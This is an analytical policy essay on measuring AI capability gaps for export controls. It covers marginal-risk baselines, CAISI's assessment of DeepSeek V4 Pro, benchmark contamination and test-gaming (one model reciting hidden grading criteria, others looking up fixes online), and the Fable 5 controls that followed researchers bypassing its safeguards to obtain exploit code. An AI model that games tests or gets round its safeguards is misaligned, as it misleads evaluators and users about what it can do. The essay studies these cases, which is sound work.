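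Supporters of marginal risk can fairly reply to part of this that catastrophes are rare and hard to predict, so estimating a model's total risk is much harder than comparing it with another model. Williams and colleagues themselves consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. The problem is a baseline that moves with every release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether their baseline is the world before modern AI or one that includes the riskiest models already available. The sixth release in the example adds 30 points, rather than 5, when measured from a fixed starting point of 40.

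Another reply is to set an absolute limit alongside the comparison with existing models. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering both, and OpenAI did so when it asked whether gpt-oss could reach High. In the example, a limit just under 70 would stop the sixth release if its developer applied it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. Once one developer has crossed the limit, others can again argue that their releases add almost nothing.

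A stricter test of equality would slow the accumulation without requiring anyone to estimate total risk, because the steps in the example add up only if developers treat "slightly better" as "equal". The EU code's rule that a new model may not outscore its reference on any relevant test would make that much harder. With the three Chinese models as the reference, gpt-oss would have broken such a rule because it outscored them on TroubleshootingBench.

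## DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026: scores on public tests and on unseen ones

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, ran its own tests on the same weights and concluded that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

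An official weighing a restriction would need to know whether Chinese developers are two months behind or eight. If the restricted model came out five months ago, a two-month lag means they have probably had a matching model for three months. An eight-month lag means they need about three more months, and the restriction may still be delaying someone.

### What each side measured

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists scores on SWE-bench Verified of 80.6 percent for V4 Pro and 80.8 for Opus 4.6. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, V4 Pro scored 90.1 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 91.3 and GPT-5.4 scored 93.0. V4 Pro's rating in programming contests was 3206, slightly above GPT-5.4's 3168.

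The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of these scores. DeepSeek made a more modest claim, writing that V4 Pro's reasoning trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Next Web called this framing unusual for a model release in *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*. On DeepSeek's internal tests of work with tools, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. By those tests, V4 Pro was at least five months behind on that kind of work, further than its public scores suggested.

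CAISI used nine tests covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The table gives the scores on seven of them, in percent.

| Test | Task | Who has the questions | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | Public | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | Public | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
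| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | Public | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | Public | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | Public | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | CAISI | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning puzzles | The ARC Prize Foundation and a few others | 46 | no score | 63 | 79 |

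V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and nearly matched it in science, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the last three tests. GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by 33 to 39 points on those three. DeepSeek had not compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, so the comparison with Opus 4.6 is more useful for working out why the two sides disagreed.

Part of the disagreement is about a public test, SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek put V4 Pro 0.2 points behind Opus 4.6, and CAISI put it 5 points behind. CAISI said it tends to get lower scores on this benchmark than other evaluators do, probably because of its prompts, scaffold and token budget. DeepSeek used its own scaffold and allowed up to 500 steps. The different setups may have affected the two models unequally.

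The hacking score is the least direct figure in the table because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 puzzles and estimated the full score statistically.

### One ability figure from many tests

CAISI combined its results with a formula inspired by item response theory, a method for comparing students who have taken exams of different difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

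p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The chance approaches 100 percent for tasks far below the model's ability and zero for tasks far above it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. The formula can place models on one scale even if they have not all taken the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

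A model's odds of success on a task are p/(1 − p), its chance of solving the task divided by its chance of failing. Under the formula, these odds equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty δ, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task.

CAISI expresses ability in points, like chess ratings. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which uses the same method, explains that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and V4 Pro's are 1 to 14, which means V4 Pro solves the task about 7 percent of the time.

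The gap looks smaller on easier tasks. When GPT-5.5 solves 99 percent of attempts, V4 Pro should solve about 88 percent. On a test split evenly between these two kinds of task, GPT-5.5 would average about 75 percent and V4 Pro about 47 percent, similar to their actual scores on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Average scores can therefore differ by less than a factor of two even when the odds differ fourteenfold.

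Opus 4.6 has 999 points, which gives it about three times V4 Pro's odds. The American model closest to V4 Pro is GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5.4, which has 749 points. The 95 percent margins of error are 28 points for V4 Pro and 46 for GPT-5.4 mini, so the data do not clearly show which is better.

### From points to months

To convert ability into a lag, CAISI plotted each model's points against its release date and drew a straight line through the American models that set a new national record. It did the same for China. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, or between one model and the point where the American line reached the same level. If the American line rises 50 points a month, a model 400 points below it today is eight months behind.

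At that rate, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error would change the lag by only about half a month. But the margin covers the uncertainty in fitting the formula to the chosen tests, not the possibility that other tests would have produced a different result.

The choice of tests matters because, when two models take the same tasks, this formula bases their estimated abilities only on their weighted totals and gives no extra credit for solving harder tasks. CAISI gave each of its five fields equal weight, then divided that weight equally among the tests in the field. If it had used only the nine tests it reported for V4 Pro, the three on which V4 Pro did worst would have carried half the weight (a fifth each for the hacking puzzles and ARC-AGI-2, and a tenth for PortBench), while the three mathematics tests together would have carried a fifth. The actual weights are more complicated because CAISI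 also used older benchmarks, but an evaluator who counted every test equally could get a different lag from the same answers.

Equal weights are reasonable for measuring general ability, but they have the same weakness as the Diffusion Rule's aggregate score for judging a restricted capability such as hacking, because results in other subjects affect the total. UK AISI avoided this by testing V4 Pro's hacking ability separately.

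The formula also assumes that one number describes each model's ability. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab on this kind of measurement, lists among its caveats that a test may measure several separate abilities (multidimensionality). V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on PUMaC. If a 460-point gap applied to mathematics, they could tie only if nearly every problem were very easy for both or too hard for both, which may be true of these school-level problems. Or V4 Pro may have been as good as GPT-5.5 at mathematics and much worse at other things, in which case no single lag describes it well.

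DeepSeek's own results support the view that the problems were too easy. On Apex, a harder mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 38.3 percent, well behind two leading American models, GPT-5.4 (54.1) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (60.9), but competitive with a third, Opus 4.6 (34.5). *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in biology, where many benchmark tasks no longer gave useful information and recent gains were concentrated in the difficult ones.

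### How contamination arises and how researchers detect it

Researchers usually publish benchmarks so that others can repeat the results. Developers then collect the questions, and often the answers, when they gather training text from the web. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to this because its tasks come from popular software projects whose fixes are public. Test questions can also enter later stages of training if a developer adds them on purpose or uses a dataset that contains them.

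Evaluators can look for contamination by checking whether a model recites test questions that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this with four Chinese base models, which are models saved after the first stage of training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then produced other questions from the same test, with correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if its text, its options or context, and its reference answer all matched the original.

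Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 35 percent of GPQA's main set, which includes the Diamond questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the base version of the smaller model released alongside V4 Pro, reproduced 9 percent of HumanEval and none of GPQA. The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell by 16.6 points, which moved it from first place to last, and the DeepSeek model's average fell by 1.5 points.

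This is fairly good evidence that leaked questions did not produce V4 Pro's high GPQA score, since DeepSeek probably gave the two models similar training text. But a larger model can memorize more, and a model may have learned from a question it cannot recite. The experiment also used base models, so it could not detect questions DeepSeek added in later training.

Rewording test questions can reveal memorization even when a model can't reproduce the questions exactly. A model that doesn't rely on familiar wording should score about the same on both versions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, so that they referred to their subjects indirectly. The scores of six models, including DeepSeek's older R1 and V3, fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. Some of the drop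 may have come from the new wording being harder to understand. Evaluators can check this by giving both versions to people.

Writing new questions of the same kind prevents a model from recalling the answers, but they must be as hard as the old ones. An easier method is to use only questions published after the model's training data ends. DeepSeek's tests included a mathematics competition from February 2026, on which V4 Pro scored 95.2 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 96.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 97.7. V4 Pro came out two months later, so most of its training probably took place before the competition, although the last stages may not have. V4 Pro nearly matched the other two models on these recent problems, which suggests that it had not simply memorized old competitions.

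A held-out benchmark gives better protection, but that protection can weaken with use. The ARC-AGI-2 set that CAISI used is "semi-private" because a few outside organizations may have seen it. Testing a closed model through its developer's service also sends the questions to the developer's computers. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers, so DeepSeek never received the PortBench tasks, but according to its July report, CAISI reached OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. The tasks were therefore better hidden from DeepSeek than from the two American companies, although there is no sign that either of those companies used them for training.

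### The evidence on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI noticed contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a setting that the task description did not mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to the later software version in which that setting appeared. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three American models for up to 15 turns about each task, trying different ways to make them recall it. OpenAI found that all three had seen some of the tasks, but it did not test a Chinese model, so the finding cannot explain a difference between V4 Pro and its American rivals.

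*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Liang and colleagues asked models to name the file that needed fixing from a task's description, without seeing the code. The models named the right file in up to 76 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but in at most 53 percent of tasks from other projects. The second figure shows that models can often guess the file from the description. The 23-point difference is a sign of memory, although files may be easier to guess in some projects than in others. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) refines the method by revealing the task description in stages, from broad to specific, and recording whether the model recalls only the file, the logic of the fix or the actual code.

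*BenchChecker* (2026) estimated how much contamination had raised scores on SWE-bench Verified. Removing the contaminated tasks lowered the success rates of the ten leading entries by up to 11.8 percent. A drop of that size would turn a score of 80 percent into about 71, a bigger change than the gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 in either side's results. The drop was more than 20 percent for every entry on tasks that take a person one to four hours, and less than 10 percent on tasks that take under an hour. Seven of the ten entries used Claude models.

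American models can memorize more public code than other models. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models build entire programs from a description, then measured how much of their code also appeared in the public originals by looking for matching runs of 12 tokens. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had 24 to 30 tasks on which more than half of these runs matched, while eight other models had none. Correcting only the Chinese model's scores for contamination could therefore produce a false gap between it and the American models.

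*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it screened SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorization and left the flagged ones out of its headline figures. If another developer doesn't do this, its published scores and Anthropic's come from different sets of tasks.

Scores can also be too high without contamination. CAISI once gave models internet access during SWE-bench Verified so they could install the software they needed. It later found that some had looked up newer versions of the code, which already contained the fix.

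None of these studies measured how much contamination raised V4 Pro's score on SWE-bench Verified. There is good reason to distrust small differences on that benchmark, but no evidence that V4 Pro gained more from contamination than Opus 4.6 did.

### Why V4 Pro did worse on some tests

V4 Pro's good public scores and poor PortBench score are consistent with contamination, but they could have other causes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes contamination from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer trains a model on similar questions or tunes it to a test's format without using the test itself. The developer may also have reported the benchmarks on which its model does best, or the model may be worse at the skills the other tests measure.

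A model trained towards a test's style should lose points when the tasks change slightly, even if it cannot recite the originals. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested a later DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, on 89 programming tasks from a public benchmark and then on modified versions of them. Its score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent, and the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. These drops suggest that the models had partly learned the benchmark instead of the general skill, but the modified tasks may have been somewhat harder. The experiment also included no American model, so it cannot show that Chinese developers train towards tests more than American ones do.

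The same researchers found signs of something worse in Kimi K3.1 Pro than tuning to a test's general style. One task asked for music in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying how high or low the voices could go. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden grading tests checked. It could not have learned those exact limits from the task, and such tuning would be unlikely to produce them.

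If DeepSeek had chosen benchmarks that flattered V4 Pro, anyone who repeated its tests would still get the same scores, but the tests it left out would show a larger gap. DeepSeek left out ARC-AGI-2, and it could not have run PortBench. However, its table includes Apex and other tests on which V4 Pro clearly lost to an American model.

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows more clearly how selection works. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks in the company's results, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or work with tools. None tested hacking, biology or chemistry, the abilities most likely to lead to a restriction.

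CAISI's comparison of V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini offers a rough test of whether V4 Pro had an unusual advantage on public questions. If it did, it should have outscored an American model of similar ability on public tests and lost that lead on unseen ones. V4 Pro led GPT-5.4 mini by an average of 3 points across the six public tests in science, mathematics and software engineering, and also by 3 points on the unseen PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini's score fell just as sharply as V4 Pro's between SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, dropping from 73 to 41 percent.

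So V4 Pro's results can be explained without a cause specific to DeepSeek. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. This comparison is limited because PortBench is a single test, V4 Pro's standard error on it was 5.4 points, and OpenAI may have trained its own model to do well on public tests. But the comparison makes contamination a less likely cause of the gap than the scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 alone would suggest.

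Two other results point to a real difference in skill. V4 Pro trailed on the hacking puzzles even though they are public, and it also trailed the leading American models at tool use in DeepSeek's internal tests. CAISI had found a similar pattern in late 2025, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, scoring 89.3 percent to GPT-5's 89.8, but scored only 40.0 percent to GPT-5's 73.5 on Cybench, an older public set of hacking tasks.

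### The objections to CAISI's result

CAISI's evaluation drew an objection on the forum Hacker News. In reply to enraged_camel's post *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a commenter called ollin offered two readings of CAISI's table. One was that DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro to public tests and the model was weaker on unfamiliar tasks. The other was that the US government had found that American models do best on tests only it can run.

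The second reading is partly wrong about the tests. The commenter counted both PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond as private, but CAISI later described CTF-Archive-Diamond as public, and a private foundation owns ARC-AGI-2. Only PortBench was entirely controlled by CAISI. Outsiders cannot check whether its tasks are fair, whether its hidden tests reject correct programs or whether it suits the way American models tend to work. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench show that well-known benchmarks can have serious flaws for years, even when anyone can inspect them.

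CAISI also has an institutional interest. It belongs to the department that promotes American exports and enforces export controls, and slides from its parent agency, NIST (2026), list "Rapid-fire Evaluation of PRC Frontier Models" among its tasks. It is less clear which result would suit the government best, since a large gap makes American products look better and suggests that chip controls are working, while a small one makes the Chinese threat look more urgent. CAISI did publish findings that favored DeepSeek, including that V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests.

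An evaluator can distort a comparison without meaning to. Ollin pointed out that overlooking software faults when testing certain models can tilt the result. Small choices can also change scores. In its July report, CAISI said that mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. If a tester investigates every odd result from a familiar American model but accepts a low score from a Chinese one, the Chinese model will look worse than it is.

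CAISI took some precautions against errors of this kind. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's GPQA-Diamond score to check its setup. The two scores, 90 and 90.1 percent, are practically identical, which is good evidence that CAISI had installed the model correctly. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test that needs no tools, so it could not reveal a problem with the scaffold or the token budget that CAISI used for PortBench and the hacking puzzles, where V4 Pro did badly. Reproducing DeepSeek's score on a programming test would have been a better check.

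CAISI also said that it had committed to its set of tests in advance and did not select them by their results. If true, this rules out the most obvious kind of manipulation. The set had changed since the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which used none of the three tests on which V4 Pro fell furthest behind. CAISI had good reason to change it, because the older tests were becoming too easy. The set changed again by July, when the assessment of GLM-5.2 added a hacking test and no longer listed ARC-AGI-2. When the set changes, part of any change in the lag can come from the tests.

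One of CAISI's charts compares the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported with only those in CAISI's own set "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind". The chart leaves out CAISI's mathematics tests, where V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only that chart would overestimate how badly V4 Pro did on tests that DeepSeek did not choose.

### Other measures of the lag

Later Chinese models have shown smaller gaps on other indices of general ability. The blogger scaling01 compared Kimi K3's lag behind the American leaders on two of them. It was about 1.5 months on an index by the company Artificial Analysis and about 5.3 months, based on a preliminary score, on an index that the research group Epoch AI calculates with item response theory.

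The Artificial Analysis index uses hand-set weights, with 58 percent going to agent tasks and short programming tasks. Epoch's method estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates models of similar ability, which CAISI's simpler formula does not do. Extending the trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index would put Chinese models ahead in late 2027, while Epoch's index does not show them catching up.

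CAISI's own estimate of the lag also shrank. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Chinese developers may have been catching up, Z.ai may have been ahead of DeepSeek, or the new set of tests may have favored Chinese models more than the old set did. A two-month difference between two models is too small to show which explanation is right.

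All these figures measure how long ago an American model reached the Chinese model's level. A government deciding whether to keep a restriction needs to know how long a foreign developer will take to match the restricted model. The two periods are equal only if both countries improve at the same steady rate. Using Epoch's scale, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic released it to selected organizations in April 2026. That is about twice the lag measured for Kimi K3. The projection is uncertain because it depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and on past trends continuing, but it shows how Chinese models can be a short time behind ordinary American products and much further behind a restricted model.

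### What a neutral judge could verify

Anyone with enough computing power can download V4 Pro and repeat the public tests. A neutral judge could check CAISI's GPQA-Diamond score, run all 285 hacking puzzles instead of a sample, and test V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified with several scaffolds and larger budgets. The judge could also ask the ARC Prize Foundation, which does not need CAISI's permission, to run both models on its semi-private puzzles.

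The lag would be harder to check. CAISI published its formula and the overall scores, but a judge would need each of the 35 models' results on every task to repeat the calculation or try different weights. Releasing those results is practical, at least for public tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page offers 36,289 individual results from 68 test subjects on 113 programming tasks. The lab fitted a similar formula to 80 percent of the results and used it to predict the rest. When comparing a success with a failure, the formula rated the success as more likely about 85 percent of the time.

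A judge cannot confirm from the published evaluation that CAISI chose its tests in advance. CAISI could make this checkable by publishing a cryptographic hash of its list of tests before testing begins. A hash is a short code calculated from a document that does not reveal the document's contents. When CAISI later published the list, anyone could recalculate the hash and see whether the list had changed.

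Outsiders would need CAISI's cooperation to check PortBench. CAISI could let an outside examiner inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, or it could publish some of them after replacing them with new ones. According to NIST, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways for people to analyze data without receiving a copy of it. Similar tools might let a foreign institute run PortBench without seeing the questions, although the institute would still have to trust that the questions were fair.

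Even without PortBench, V4 Pro would trail Opus 4.6 by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2 and by about 14 on the hacking puzzles. The finding that it had not caught up with Opus 4.6 in every area therefore does not depend on PortBench, which only CAISI can run. The eight-month figure is less certain because it also depends on the weights, the trend lines and the rest of the tests.

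## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: whether other models could do the same thing

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks. Two months later, Anthropic defended Claude Fable 5 with a much narrower comparison, limited to the outputs that had alarmed the US government.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign nationals living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable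 5 returned the next day.

### What the government said it feared

The order was an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review describes as a tool for confidentially telling one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

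Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as applying to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A Commerce Control List entry, like the one for etching tools, describes characteristics that officials can look for in a foreign product. An order that names a company's models doesn't, so someone first has to work out which ability the government is worried about.

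On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to one model or also present in others, including open-weight ones (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and what would lead it to withdraw the order.

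Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model, and that assessing models was CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). He said other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. None of his reported answers included a comparison with another model.

### The reproduction test

Anthropic's defense was a reproduction test, which checks whether other models can produce the outputs that caused the alarm. If they can, the restricted model has added nothing to what people could already do, at least for those outputs.

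Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. On the day of the order, Anthropic described the flaws it had seen as minor, relatively simple and previously known. It said other public models could find them without any bypass, but the only one it named was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an American closed model. Anthropic's claim addressed marginal risk but was not yet evidence of foreign availability.

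Anthropic published the fuller results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) on the day the controls ended. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

Anthropic's method is a good one for the narrow question of whether other models could do the same thing. The government had reacted to a specific report, and Anthropic tested the contents of that report, whereas benchmark scores would have shown Fable 5's general capability. If the outputs themselves justified an export control, consistency would have required one for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 too, and no US order could have kept Kimi K2.7 from Chinese military intelligence.

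### What the matching outputs prove

The test showed that the models' outputs matched, which is a much weaker result than showing that the models are equally capable. A task that Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to distinguish between stronger models. Kimi K2.7 and Mythos 5 could both pass it and still be years apart in their ability to attack a well-defended network. Anthropic did not claim that the models were equally capable, and in the same post it described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

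The outputs were also a small sample of what the bypass might have produced. Suppose one in five of the flaws that people could find with it were beyond every other model. A random sample of five flaws would include none of those about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and it would take 14 flaws to bring that chance below 5 percent. Amazon's sample was not random, because the researchers had chosen the code.

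Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Contamination could have helped the models find the catalogued flaws but not the planted ones. Even with the planted flaws, though, the researchers knew there was something to find.

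An attacker usually doesn't know which files are flawed. Most files in a large program have no serious flaw, so a model that raises too many false alarms is of little use. Imagine a program with 1,000 files, of which five are flawed, and two models that each flag 90 percent of the flawed files. The weaker model also flags 10 percent of the sound files, and the stronger one flags 0.5 percent of them. The weaker model would flag about 104 files, of which only one in 23 would be flawed. The stronger model would flag nine or ten, and nearly half would be flawed. A test made up only of flawed files would miss this difference, because both models would score 90 percent.

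Anthropic's post reports that the other models "could identify" the flaws, but doesn't give the number of attempts, the number of false alarms or the cost. A model that succeeds once in 50 tries would fit that description, as would one that succeeds every time. The finding shows that other models can produce the output, but gives little indication of how much effort Fable 5 would save a user.

Anthropic also had a strong interest in the answer, since it had lost the use of its two newest products. It is unlikely to have invented the evidence, because it worked through it with the government and Amazon, but neither appears to have published its own results. An independent laboratory with the report and ordinary access to GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could repeat the test in days, without needing Fable 5.

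### The outputs or the model behind them

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side on June 13, as summarized in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had reported the bypass, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, Amodei refused and the government then acted "reluctantly". Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

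Sacks also rejected Anthropic's view that the bypass wasn't serious. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards added, and Sacks regarded Mythos 5 as a cyberweapon, so he considered any bypass of the safeguards serious. CyberScoop reported a related argument from the government that if American researchers could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

On Sacks's view, the specific flaws Amazon reported hardly matter. They were a sign that the safeguards could be bypassed, and the danger was what else a bypass might allow. The reproduction test doesn't measure that danger, because it covers only what the model produced in this case. But Sacks's argument is also incomplete, because a bypass can unblock one kind of request and leave the rest blocked. Anthropic said this one had exposed no ability specific to Mythos. It had also said at launch that some bypasses were inevitable, so a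 rule that treats every bypass as serious would keep every strong model off the market.

A better experiment would collect hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can do and no other available model can, then try each one on Fable 5 with the bypass. If Fable 5 solved one of 60 such tasks, the bypass would be a minor problem. If it solved 50, Sacks would have been right, even though every flaw in Amazon's report was ordinary. Anthropic's post contains no such results.

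Moussouris thought that the order was a mistake, that the behavior in the report was ordinary defensive work, and that Anthropic could not remove it without making the model worse at repairing software. Other security experts agreed, and a group of them signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, though most had not read the report. Moussouris's opinion carries more weight because it is based on the report. Moussouris also serves on one of the Commerce Department's Technical Advisory Committees, which can certify foreign availability under Part 768.

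Moussouris also predicted that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos "within months". The post gives no test results to support this, and the prediction implies that those models did not match them yet. A control that delays an adversary by a few months still denies it the capability for that time, whether or not the delay justifies the control's drawbacks.

Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House issued the order partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the bypass. If the suspicion did play a part, tests on Fable 5's outputs were irrelevant to it, because the group would have had the model without Fable 5's safeguards.

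### Why the controls ended

The government lifted the controls in exchange for commitments from Anthropic, not because it had found an equal model elsewhere. In the letter withdrawing the controls, which The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes from a Reuters report, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, also says Anthropic made these commitments in exchange for the government dropping the license requirement. Lutnick's public statement, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, mentions working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve"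 Fable 5 and does not mention any other model.

The government lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 the same day as those on Fable 5, though nobody had claimed that a foreign model could match Mythos 5. The existence of a matching foreign model could therefore explain, at most, the decision on Fable 5.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier doesn't change the model's ability, and Fable 5 can still find the flaws if a request gets through. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws, so the classifier probably did little to stop anyone from finding them. It did address the administration's complaint that Anthropic had refused to repair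 its safeguards.

Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is about how hard the safeguards are to bypass, not whether a Chinese model has the capabilities they restrict. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the original order is harder to explain, because the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the order treated as inadequate.

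A company facing a similar order can't cite this case as a precedent for lifting a control on grounds of foreign availability. The members of Congress had asked what criteria would lead to withdrawal, and the outcome suggests that cooperation mattered more than any comparison of models.

### Capability gain

Anthropic then tried to turn its argument into a general standard. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate how serious a bypass is, and published an early version at the start of July. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

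The rating combines four scores. Capability gain measures how far a successful bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks the technique works on. The other two scores measure how much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack and how easily someone could obtain the technique. Evaluators add the scores to get a minimum level, which they can raise if they think the total understates the danger.

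Capability gain is scored first. If the score is zero, the process ends and the finding is rated informational, however broad or easy to use the technique is. If Anthropic's reproduction test was right, Amazon's finding would seem to be informational. The whole rating would then depend on one comparison with other models, which in June Anthropic had run itself.

Under the draft, attackers' existing tools can include other publicly deployed resources, and the June outline expressly counted weaker AI models. This baseline is broader than foreign availability because it can include closed American models. OpenAI could then point to Claude, and Anthropic to GPT, and each would find that a bypass of its own model added little. Both comparisons would be accurate, but a government that could restrict both models would learn little from them.

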